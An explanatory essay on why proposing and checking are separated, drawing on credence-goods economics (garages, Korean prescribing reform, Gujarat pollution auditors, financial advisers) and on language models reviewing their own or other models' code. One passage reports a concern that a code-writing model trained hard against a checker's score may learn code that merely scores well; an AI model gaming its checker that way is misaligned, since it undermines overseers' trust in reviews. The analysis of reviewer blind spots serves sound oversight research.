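# Conflict of interest and shared blind spots as reasons to separate proposing from checking

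## What are the two reasons for separating the proposer from the checker?

In many fields, one party, the proposer, produces a diagnosis, plan, answer or piece of work, and another, the checker, judges whether it is good before anyone acts on it. Companies have outside auditors examine their accounts, and software teams have a second programmer read each change before it goes into the product. There are two reasons to separate these roles. The proposer may gain from a wrong answer, or it may be honest but unable to see the faults in its own work. An arrangement that addresses one problem may do nothing about the other.

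Two cases show the difference. In one, a mechanic finds a fault in a car and sells the repair. In the other, a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes computer code and then reviews it.

### The mechanic

Suppose a car sometimes fails to start, and a mechanic inspects it, reports that the starter motor has worn out and offers to replace it. The owner cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right, even if the car starts reliably after the repair, because a loose battery cable produces the same symptom and the mechanic will reconnect the cable when replacing the starter. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was necessary or done properly.

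Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three things that can go wrong in such a market. Undertreatment is a repair too small for the problem, overtreatment is a more expensive repair than the problem requires, and overcharging is a bill for work the mechanic never did. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a leaking cooler. Replacing the whole cooler when a new gasket would have stopped the leak is overtreatment, and fitting the gasket but billing for a cooler is overcharging. Asking for the old part back, which is common advice, guards against overcharging, but it guards against overtreatment only if the customer can tell by looking at the part that it still worked.

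The mechanic has a conflict of interest because the person giving the judgment gains if it goes one way, whether or not it is true. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing professional judgment. By this definition, even an entirely honest mechanic on commission has one.

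Jackson and Schneider (2013), in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, studied 11 shops of an American repair chain, where mechanics on commission earned between 14 and 20 percent of the revenue they brought in. When a mechanic's rate rose by one percentage point, that mechanic's revenue rose by 11.7 percent. The mechanics did not work more hours or do more repairs, but shifted towards more expensive ones. The cars may have needed some of those repairs, so the figure does not measure fraud, but pay evidently affected what the mechanics sold.

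### The language model

A language model is a program with many adjustable settings, often billions. Its developer first tunes them by having the program predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the score can come from running tests or from a second language model that reads and grades the attempt. Researchers call this second model an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model). In one experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge reads a program and its tests and predicts whether the program would pass each test, and the predictions add up to a reward. This is an evaluator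 reward, meaning that it depends on an evaluator's verdict and only indirectly on whether the code works.

OpenAI's setup is close to the second case. Its system Codex writes changes to software, and a reviewer comments on problems in them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the writer and reviewer as "the same underlying model with different tasks". The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46 percent of those comments led the author to alter the code. So a model can find real faults in work produced by the same model.

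Codex earns no commission, so the more obvious worry about it is a shared blind spot. This is a kind of fault that the proposer tends to make and the checker tends to miss for a common reason, such as the same training or the same hard cases. GitHub's coding assistant also reviews its own plans and code, and GitHub gives shared blind spots as its reason for taking the reviewer from another model family, meaning a different developer's models with their own architecture, training data or training methods. When one of Anthropic's Claude models does the work, one of OpenAI's GPT models reviews it.

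A small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) illustrates a blind spot. One program in the test computes how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, and a planted bug swaps the required times for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude reviewed the program five times, and each time it gave the swapped figures as the official rule and passed the code. Codex also missed the bug all five times, while Google's Gemini caught it on every run. Claude and Codex had no obvious gain from the error. This part of the test had only five planted bugs, so it is closer to an anecdote than a measurement.

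### What gets past a checker

The damage in either case comes down to one multiplication. Call the share of faulty proposals that a checker passes its miss rate. Then

share of work that is bad and gets through = proposer's error rate × checker's miss rate on those errors.

Suppose a proposer gets 10 percent of its work wrong and a checker misses 20 percent of faults. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, 100 are faulty and the checker approves 20 of those, so 2 percent of the work is bad and approved. This estimate holds only if the checker misses 20 percent of this particular proposer's faults. A checker might miss 20 percent of faults when tested on a mixed collection of other people's errors, but 80 percent of the faults this proposer makes. It would then catch only a fifth of the bad work and approve the other 80 pieces, which is 8 percent of all the work and four times the rate the test predicted.

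People can make the same miscalculation when they add more checkers. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of faults and fail independently, together they miss only 4 percent. Zietsman points out that if they have the same blind spots, their joint miss rate approaches that of one checker alone, which is 20 percent in this example.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate close to 80 percent. Six models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context, a new session in which the checker sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. On average, they accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers.

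A conflict of interest can also raise the miss rate. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that car owners were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. An inspector who depends on returning customers therefore has a reason to pass a car despite seeing a fault. The formula treats this the same as a blind spot, because both enter it through the miss rate.

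Britain's yearly roadworthiness test, the MOT, provides a real value for the product of the error rate and the miss rate. According to What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*, government examiners retested 1,487 cars in 2023–24 and concluded that garages had wrongly passed 10.7 percent and wrongly failed 3.0 percent. If each car is treated as a proposal, which its owner presents as fit for the road, the 10.7 percent is that product. It doesn't show either rate separately or why the testers were wrong. A tester may pass a bad tyre to keep a customer, or may misjudge it.

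Wrongly failing a car is the opposite mistake, a false alarm, in which the checker reports a fault that isn't there. False alarms add up quickly when most of the work is sound. A checker that wrongly flags 10 percent of the 900 good pieces of work in the example above raises 90 false alarms, more than the 80 real faults it catches at its best. A blind spot, in the sense used here, only produces misses, but an interest can lead to either mistake, depending on what the checker sells. An inspector who depends on returning customers gains from misses, while a mechanic who will repair any reported faults gains from false alarms.

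We can't infer a checker's motive from its errors, though. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes CriticGPT, a model the company trained to criticise code. Its developers could make it look for problems more aggressively, but it then invented more of them, although no one was selling repairs. Misses can be deliberate too. Trębacz and colleagues set their reviewer to withhold comments in doubtful cases, accepting a somewhat higher miss rate because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

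### Removing a motive and adding a look

One remedy for the mechanic's conflict of interest is to forbid whoever diagnoses the fault from selling the repair. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* presents this as perhaps the simplest way to secure honest service, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the familiar example of doctors who prescribe drugs and pharmacists who sell them. The rule removes the profit from a false diagnosis, but it does not add a second examination. A pharmacist may query a dangerous dose but does not examine the patient, and a garage that works from someone else's diagnosis repairs what the diagnosis lists. If the diagnostician honestly mistook a loose cable for a dead starter, the customer still pays for a new starter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that experts may differ in their ability to diagnose, but they leave this problem out of their pricing model because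 they consider it less specific to credence goods.

An undercover test in Canada found both kinds of failure. For CTV News' *Garages fail battery test*, the Automobile Protection Association, a consumer group, loosened the battery cable on two otherwise sound cars and took them to 19 garages. Six garages found the loose cable. Four could not find it and did no unnecessary work. Three recommended unnecessary work, and six carried it out and charged for it. A ban on selling repairs would not have helped with the four that only missed the cable, because they sold no repairs. It is hard to say whether a ban would have helped with the other nine, because a garage that replaces a good part may know the part is good or may sincerely believe it has failed.

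To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that 10 of every 100 diagnoses are wrong, 4 because the mechanic wanted the sale and 6 by honest mistake.

- Forbid the sale, and the 6 honest mistakes remain.
- Allow the sale but have a fully independent second mechanic look at every car, with a miss rate of 20 percent, and 2 wrong diagnoses get through.
- Give that second mechanic a cut of the sale, so that all 4 profitable errors pass along with 20 percent of the honest ones, and 5.2 get through.
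- Take away the cut but give the second mechanic the same training as the first, so that 80 percent of the honest mistakes pass and 20 percent of the others, and 5.6 get through.

The ban does worst here only because most of the errors were honest. With 8 dishonest errors and 2 honest ones, the ban would leave 2 errors, as few as the fully independent mechanic would, without inspecting any car twice. So choosing a remedy requires knowing why the proposer makes errors, which can't be determined from the error rate or the miss rate.

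For AI systems, the usual remedy is a second review, and the results vary with who does it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one review by the original model plus one by another developer's model caught 56.7 percent of 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. However, the other model may just have been the better reviewer.

### Four combinations

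Engineers who check spacecraft software have long asked for both kinds of separation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) takes its definition of independence from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Technical independence, which mainly guards against blind spots, means that the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product, independently of the developer. Financial independence, which mainly guards against conflicts of interest, means that an organisation other than the developer's holds the checkers' budget. The definition also requires managerial independence, which means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how. This seems to help with both problems, because such an organisation is harder to pressure and less likely to look only where the developer looked.

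Since interests and blind spots can vary separately, a checker can stand in any of four relations to a proposer.

| | Same blind spots | Different blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| **Same interest** | A mechanic on commission takes a second look at the car before selling the repair | A colleague in the same garage, on the same commission but with different training, looks at the car |
| **Different interest** | OpenAI's code reviewer, which has the same underlying model as the code writer but separate training for reviewing (Trębacz and colleagues) | NASA's software checkers, with their own methods, management and budget |

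In the OpenAI cell, "interest" means reward, and it is an open question whether a reward gives a model anything like a mechanic's stake in the sale. Trębacz and colleagues raise a related concern that a code writer trained too hard against one checker's score may learn to produce overcautious or stylised code that scores well with that checker. This is part of why they train the reviewer for human programmers as a separate task. The writer and reviewer still share the same underlying model, so any gap in its knowledge is likely to affect both.

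Different models share some blind spots but not others. Gemini knew the fuel rule that Claude and Codex got wrong, but all four reviewers missed another bug in Zietsman's test on every run, a violation of a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes. Code can also be checked without another model. Zietsman wrote out the required behaviour of each program as scenarios that a computer can run against the code, and these caught all five bugs, including the one that every model missed. Zietsman concedes that the scenarios had an unfair advantage, because their author already knew where the bugs were.

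## Why may a diagnostician be barred from selling the treatment, and does the bar work?

A mechanic who diagnoses a fault and also sells the repair has a financial interest in the diagnosis, but the profit from a false diagnosis depends on prices. In the standard economic model of credence goods, the mechanic gains nothing by lying at certain prices. If real markets always settled on those prices, a law separating diagnosis from treatment would be unnecessary, so the case for such a law rests on the reasons markets often fail to do so.

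### Prices that make honesty free

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of a credence good in 1973. When Dulleck and Kerschbamer surveyed the field in 2006, there were many models of markets for these goods, and some that looked alike led to contradictory conclusions. Their own model reproduces most of the earlier results and is simple enough to work through with small numbers.

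Suppose half of customers have a small problem and half have a big one, but none of them knows which they have. The big treatment costs an expert 6 to provide and fixes either problem, while the small treatment costs 2 and fixes only the small one. The expert examines the customer to find out which problem it is, and the customer then has to accept whatever treatment that expert recommends. Customers can verify which treatment they received, which rules out overcharging, but they can't tell whether the small treatment would have been enough.

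What the expert does now depends on the margins, meaning the price of each treatment minus its cost.

| Price of big and small treatment | Margin on big | Margin on small | What the expert gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 1 | Nothing in particular, so honesty is free |
| 8 and 3 | 2 | 1 | The big treatment every time |
| 7 and 4 | 1 | 2 | The small treatment every time |

At prices of 7 for the big treatment and 3 for the small one, the expert earns 1 either way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the expert is then honest, and they point out that slight guilt about cheating would have the same effect. At 8 and 3, the expert earns an extra 1 by giving the big treatment to a customer with a small problem. That customer gets a working car and notices nothing wrong, but the expert has spent 6 on a problem that would have cost 2 to fix. Since half the customers have small problems,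 the waste averages 2 per customer. At 7 and 4, the expert earns more from the small treatment, so customers with big problems leave with cars that still don't work. They at least notice, and a guarantee or a liability rule may protect them.

In the model, experts voluntarily choose equal margins because customers can work out from the price list which treatment an expert is tempted to sell. A customer who sees a price of 8 for the big treatment and 3 for the small one knows that the bill will be 8 whatever is wrong. If the expert instead charged 10 and 6, an honestly treated customer would still pay 8 on average, but the expert would earn 4 per customer rather than 2 because no money would be spent on unnecessary work. Competition between experts pushes the margins down (in the model, to zero) but keeps them equal.

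This requires customers to know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Most car owners don't know what a garage pays for a starter motor. In medicine, the expert often doesn't set the prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), who found that the frequency of caesarean births responded to the difference between what health insurance programmes paid for a caesarean and for a normal birth.

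Prices that look neutral may not be, either. Many garages charge the same hourly rate for every job, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest might be evidence of equal margins, but an hour of unnecessary work costs a garage much less when no other car is waiting. They make the same point about taxis, where a detour costs the driver the next fare at busy times but almost nothing at quiet times.

Equal margins remove the mechanic's reason to lie, but they don't reward a careful examination. Bester and Dahm (2015), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, drop the assumption that the expert learns the truth for free. Suppose a proper examination takes time worth 0.5 to the mechanic. At prices of 7 and 3, a mechanic earns 0.5 by examining the car and 1 by guessing.

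### A diagnostician with nothing to sell

Suppose that one expert examines the customer for a flat fee of 1 and another supplies whatever the first prescribes, at the bad prices of 8 and 3. The supplier would still rather sell the big treatment, but the customer has a prescription and can see whether the supplier followed it. The diagnostician receives 1 whatever they prescribe. This arrangement is more robust than equal margins, because it works even if the customer knows nothing about costs and the margins are very unequal.

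A kickback removes the protection that separation gives the customer. The supplier earns 2 on a big treatment and 1 on a small one, so it can pay the diagnostician 0.5 for each big treatment prescribed and still earn more than on a small one. The diagnostician now earns 1.5 for finding a big problem and 1 for finding a small one. Together the two experts gain 1 from each false diagnosis, the same as the single expert gained before the split. Separation therefore protects the customer only if the two don't collude to share that gain. They can share it without any payment per patient, for example if the diagnostician owns part of the supplier's business.

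Paying a doctor for every referral, whatever the treatment, distorts the decision to refer. According to *Referrals in Healthcare Markets*, a general practitioner who receives a substantial payment from a specialist for each patient may refer everyone, and such payments are banned as unethical in all major Western healthcare markets. But some theoretical work finds that referral fees make markets more efficient. A doctor who loses income by referring a patient has a reason to keep cases that a specialist would treat better, and a fee can make up for the loss.

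Under a flat fee, as under equal margins, a careless diagnostician earns as much as a careful one. The economist Asher Wolinsky warned in 1993 that separating diagnosis from treatment would create new problems with the diagnostician's incentives. Bester and Dahm propose making the diagnostician's pay depend on whether the treatment works. But often only the patient knows whether it worked, as with pain, and a patient who pays less when treatment fails can save money by falsely reporting that it failed.

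Suppose a patient tries the small treatment first and moves on to the big one if it fails. An expert who both diagnoses and treats might earn 5 if the small treatment works and 3 if it doesn't, which gives the expert a reason to diagnose carefully. But then a patient who has recovered can save 2 by claiming the small treatment failed. Having the patient pay 5 in both cases removes the reason to lie, but it also removes the expert's reason to take care.

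With two experts, the patient can pay 5 whether or not the treatment succeeds, while the diagnostician still has 2 at stake. After a success, the diagnostician receives 2 and the supplier 3. After a failure, the diagnostician receives nothing and the supplier 5. This example leaves out the cost of the second treatment, but it illustrates the principle behind Bester and Dahm's result. They show that separation always makes the best possible outcome attainable, even though nobody can observe how hard the diagnostician worked.

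In their model, a single expert can also achieve the best outcome if a failed first treatment causes no costly delay, or if the examination is either cheap or very expensive. Separation helps in the remaining cases, when the examination is moderately expensive and the problem is hard to guess beforehand. Collusion would defeat this scheme too, because if the two experts pool their money, they collect 5 whether or not the treatment works, and the diagnostician no longer has a reason to take care. Bester and Dahm also mention an earlier model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in which experts compete to give diagnoses and the outcome stays inefficient even after separation.

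### What the rules forbid

Until 2000, doctors and pharmacists in South Korea both prescribed drugs and sold them. *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008) traces the doctors' drug sales to the late 1970s, when the government introduced public health insurance and kept the charges for medical services low. Clinics and hospitals made up the lost income by selling drugs at a profit. In the model's terms, the government had lowered the margin on advice and left a high one on medicines.

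Since 1 July 2000, doctors may not dispense medicines to outpatients and pharmacists may not prescribe them, although anyone can still buy painkillers and antacids at a pharmacy without a prescription. The government first discussed the change in 1963, and opposition from the doctors' and pharmacists' associations was one reason it took so long. The law has exceptions. *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region of separation for drug prescribing* (Yuk, Han and colleagues, 2015) lists islands and rural areas without a medical institution, places where the medical institution and the pharmacy are more than a kilometre apart, and some military zones. Pharmacists may still prescribe there, so the government accepted the conflict of interest in those places to spare people the inconvenience.

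Texas has a similar rule for mould in buildings. The Texas Occupations Code's *Conflict of Interest; Disclosure Required* section bars a licence holder from both assessing and removing mould on the same project. It also bars anyone from owning an interest in both the firm that assesses a project and the firm that cleans it up, and it requires licensed companies to tell the state who their owners are. The ownership ban covers assessors who send customers to a removal company they partly own. The code exempts licence holders whom a school district employs to work on its own buildings, presumably because they don't earn more by finding more mould.

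The ban applies project by project, so this section lets a company assess one building and clean another. Two companies could therefore find work for each other, each assessing the buildings that the other cleans. The ownership clause would not stop them, since neither needs to own a share in the other.

The Stark Law, a US federal rule, restricts doctors from referring Medicare and Medicaid patients (those covered by public insurance for older people and people on low incomes) to facilities in which the doctors have a financial interest. Bester and Dahm describe an exception to Medicare's general prohibition on such referrals, for a type of radiation therapy for prostate cancer. The US Government Accountability Office found that when providers began referring patients to their own radiation services, the share of their prostate cancer patients whom they sent for this therapy rose from 37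 to 56 percent, although cheaper and equally appropriate treatments were available. The rise is large and in the direction the model predicts, but a practice may also invest in the equipment because its doctors have come to believe in the treatment.

### What happened when diagnosticians stopped selling

Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested separation in a laboratory market. When one physician both diagnosed and treated, they saw significant overtreatment and a smaller amount of undertreatment, which theory had not predicted. They then required a different physician to diagnose and prescribe for free. Overtreatment fell, but undertreatment became more frequent and offset part of the gain. This may be partly because an unpaid diagnostician has no financial reason to favour the big treatment or to choose the right one.

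Greiner and colleagues also let the two physicians set prices independently, and this made the market less efficient. The combined price was often more than patients could expect to gain from treatment, so they stayed away. For example, if treatment is worth 10 to the patient and each physician charges 6, each price is below the value of the treatment, but the patient would have to pay 12 in total.

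Sylvia Park, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues (2005) compared antibiotic prescribing in South Korea before and after the country banned doctors from dispensing drugs. *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, an American government summary of their study, reports that the share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics fell from 80.8 to 72.8 percent. Among patients with bacterial illnesses, it fell only from 91.6 to 89.7 percent. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so doctors cut back mainly where the drugs were useless. This fits the idea that profit had been inflating prescriptions. A shortage of antibiotics would probably have affected both groups.

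But nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses still received an antibiotic after the ban, from doctors who were no longer allowed to sell it. This kind of prescribing fell by only about a tenth after the ban, so the remaining prescriptions need another explanation. Kim and Ruger mention that doctors responded to patients' expectations, and some doctors may have believed that the drugs would help.

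Even the fall of 8 percentage points may not be entirely due to the ban. In 1999, before the separation took effect, the government had begun to reimburse hospitals for what they actually paid for a drug rather than its official list price, to remove the profit from buying at a discount. Kim and Ruger also report that antibiotic production and imports kept rising after the reform, and they consider it unclear how much of the improvement in prescribing came from the separation.

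The exempt regions allow another comparison, though a rough one. Yuk and colleagues analysed drug purchases between 2011 and 2013 by 16,455 pharmacies, 309 of them in exempt regions. Painkillers and related drugs made up 15.2 percent of drug spending at pharmacies in exempt regions and 9.3 percent elsewhere. Adjusting for differences between the pharmacies and their regions reduced the gap to 3.2 percentage points. Steroids also made up a larger share in the exempt regions, but antibiotics did not.

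This can't all be attributed to profit. Half the pharmacists in exempt regions were at least 66 years old, compared with 22 percent elsewhere, and many of their customers had no doctor nearby. Pharmacists also have less training in diagnosis than doctors. Exempt pharmacies therefore have both a financial stake in the sale and a greater chance of honest error, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

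Over a longer period, Korean doctors did prescribe antibiotics much less often for coughs and colds. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016) reports that the share of prescriptions for acute upper respiratory infections that included antibiotics fell from 72.9 percent in 2002 to 42.7 percent in 2013 at primary care facilities. The separation was already in force in 2002, so it alone can't easily explain the later decline. In the meantime, the government had introduced reviews of antibiotic use and public reporting, which add scrutiny without changing the doctor's margin. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Antimicrobial Usage Patterns in Korea*, found that total prescriptions of antimicrobials, the wider class of drugs that includes antibiotics, still rose from 15.9 to 24.2 standard daily doses per 1,000 people per day between 2002 and 2013.

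The law also did not stop sellers from influencing doctors. Kim and Ruger report that the average number of drugs per case fell from 6.09 in 1999 to 5.80 in 2001, while the cost of drugs per episode of illness rose by 11.8 percent. Doctors were choosing more expensive drugs. At clinics, high-price prescriptions rose from 26 to 34 percent of the total in the year to March 2001. Some of this may be innocent, since a doctor who neither buys nor sells the drugs has little reason to think about their price. But foreign drug companies also began giving doctors sizable non-cash benefits, which Kim and Ruger say affected what doctors prescribed. This is close to the kickback in the model, since the manufacturer gives part of its margin to the prescriber.

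### Choosing and paying the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor measured the pollution and didn't run the factory, so the roles were already separate. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more work.

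The rules included other safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. None of these safeguards seems to have worked well. Factories that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

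The trial covered 473 factories. About half stayed under the existing system, and the other half entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks and without announcing the visit.
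- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported only 7 percent of these factories as above the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from factory boilers, but the repeat measurements put 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making numbers up. Some of the invented readings were too high, since the colleges found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting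 a figure just inside the limit took less work than documenting a very low one, so the auditors were probably saving effort as well as pleasing the client.

Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Under the old system, about 44 percent of the repeat readings broke the limit, so if auditors hardly ever reported a violation that wasn't there, they missed roughly two-thirds of the real ones. By the same calculation, they missed roughly one in seven under the new system.

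Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the old miss rate. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and they reported higher pollution under the new one. A firm that didn't know how to measure soot would have failed at both kinds of factory. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than under the old system about six months after the last audits. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

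We can't tell from the trial how much of this came from no longer letting factories choose and pay their auditors, because all the changes were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody repeated the measurements. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even if someone checked a fifth of their readings. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would have little reason to do it. They also found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year. The bonus addresses the same problem as Bester and Dahm's payments to the diagnostician, but it is easier to run because it can be based on an outsider's measurements of soot rather than a patient's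 word.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. 39 percent of auditors' readings for particulate matter still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

### What separation costs

The fee for an independent audit in Gujarat was 21,000 rupees (about 420 US dollars at the researchers' exchange rate) more than the average factories had been paying, and the repeat measurements were an additional expense. Most of the increase paid for work the old auditors should have been doing anyway, so it should not all be counted as a cost of separation.

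South Korea paid more obviously for the separation itself. Doctors threatened to close their clinics over the income they expected to lose. To win them over, the government raised consultation fees for outpatients by 72 percent and prescribing fees fivefold. Average annual income per clinic rose from 299 million won in 1998, before clinics lost their drug sales, to 338 million in 2001. The hoped-for savings on medicines didn't appear. According to Yuk and colleagues, drug spending grew from 1.0 percent of South Korea's economy in 2000 to 1.6 percent in 2010, while the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose only from 1.3 to 1.4 percent between 2000 and 2005 and stayed there.

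Patients also had to make an extra trip. Kim and Ruger cite a consumer survey in which transport difficulties and lost time made it harder to get to doctors and pharmacies. In the pricing example, an expert who always sells the big treatment wastes an average of 2 per customer. If visiting a separate diagnostician costs each customer more than 2 in fees, time and travel, a ban costs more than the overtreatment it prevents. A ban therefore makes more sense for expensive treatments that people often don't need than for cheap treatments that most people do need.

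Partial separation may arise in some markets without a law. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a model by Wolinsky in which some garages specialise in small repairs and price big ones so high that nobody accepts. These garages gain nothing by inventing a big problem, because the customer will take it elsewhere. Customers go to them first and visit a full-service garage only if the problem turns out to be big. If half the customers have big problems, only that half pays for two diagnoses, which is still cheaper than sending everyone to two businesses. The model assumes that a garage can't get away with a repair too small for the problem, and that a second diagnosis is fairly cheap.

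For some problems, a second diagnosis is expensive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a broken part inside a gearbox, where the repair is more or less a by-product of finding the fault. An independent diagnostician would have to take the gearbox apart, put it back together and send the car to another garage, where a mechanic would take the gearbox apart again. Much of surgery is like this, but prescribing a drug is easy to separate from dispensing it.

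Separating diagnosis from repair can also deprive the diagnostician of feedback. The mechanic who opens the gearbox sees whether the diagnosis was right, but a diagnostician in another building may never hear about it. Even an honest diagnostician could go on making the same mistake for years.

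## How can self-interest be told from honest error in human experts?

Banning experts from selling the repairs they recommend prevents only the unnecessary repairs that come from greed, so a regulator needs to know how many are honest mistakes. Economists have tried to separate the two by looking at what experts choose when their own money is at stake, by removing the profit from a wrong answer to see whether the answer changes, and by checking whether mistakes tend to favour the more profitable option.

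### What experts buy for themselves

Suppose a financial adviser puts a client into an expensive fund that pays the adviser a commission. An adviser who knows that cheaper funds do better would likely keep their own savings in those, so one who also holds the expensive fund probably believes it is a good investment.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, made this comparison with records from two large Canadian firms on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, so they had a motive to recommend expensive ones. But the funds in their own portfolios charged an average of 2.44 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.35 percent their clients paid. Advisers and clients both chased funds that had recently done well and almost never bought index funds, which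 cheaply track the whole market. After costs, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive benchmarks.

To test whether the clients already wanted these funds and had found like-minded advisers, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the business. Most of these clients passed as a group to one new adviser at the same firm, so they had little say in choosing the replacement. After the switch, their purchases matched the new adviser's more than four times as often as before.

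Advisers might also buy bad funds for show, so that they can tell clients they own the same ones. An earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), describes several checks on this. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the period and no longer had clients to impress. Those who kept a portfolio at their old firm still favoured actively managed funds, and the funds they bought were about as expensive for their type as before. Showing off also doesn't explain the funds that advisers bought only for themselves, which were more expensive than the ones they bought only for clients. The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying the clients' portfolios.

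Australia and Britain banned commissions in 2012 and 2013. Such a ban may lower clients' costs, but advisers who follow their own bad advice will go on recommending active funds and frequent trading. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest better education or screening of advisers instead, though they admit that a regulator would then have to define good advice, which could limit investors' choices.

Linnainmaa and colleagues don't conclude that commissions are harmless. Commissions may influence other advisers, and a firm could profit by hiring only people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Each adviser would then pass the test, even though the firm had a conflict of interest. They doubt that this happened in their sample, because the advisers were franchisees whom the firms barely screened. The financial industry also has an interest in the finding, and five financial institutions gave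 55,000 Canadian dollars towards the research. But the study could easily have embarrassed the industry by finding that advisers kept index funds for themselves.

Other experts do choose differently for themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bronnenberg and others in which pharmacists and chefs were less likely to buy national brands than cheaper store brands. So the comparison can show that experts know better than the average customer.

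*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied people who worked in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments. After American house prices crashed in 2007–2009, many people suspected that these insiders had seen the crash coming and kept selling these investments. If so, they should at least have been careful with their own homes. Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level staff from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their homes through public records. They compared them with 400 share analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property, whose homes they traced in the same way.

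The securitisation staff bought more housing during the boom. In 2005, they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than in New York. Bonuses might explain some of the buying. The analysts are a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose. Over the whole decade, the securitisation staff did worse on their homes than either other group.

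Different bonuses might have made these people more careful about which loans they packaged, but they still would not have known that house prices were about to fall. However, the evidence is about house prices in general. Cheng and colleagues mention emails from lawsuits in which staff called particular mortgage investments garbage. Someone can know that a loan is bad and still believe that the house behind it will keep gaining value.

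### Taking the profit out of a prescription

Experts' private choices are a useful comparison only when the experts face the same decision as their customers. A doctor whose throat is healthy doesn't have to decide whether to take an antibiotic. The economists Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and Juanjuan Meng instead changed what doctors stood to gain.

Researchers sent standardised patients, people trained to present the same complaint to every doctor, to hospitals in China. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review of such studies, explains that hospitals in Beijing had responded to budget cuts by giving doctors a share of the sales they generated at the hospital pharmacy. All the patients described a viral sore throat, but some indicated that they would buy their medicine at the hospital and others at an outside pharmacy. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85 percent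 of visits when they could profit from the sale and in 14 percent when they could not.

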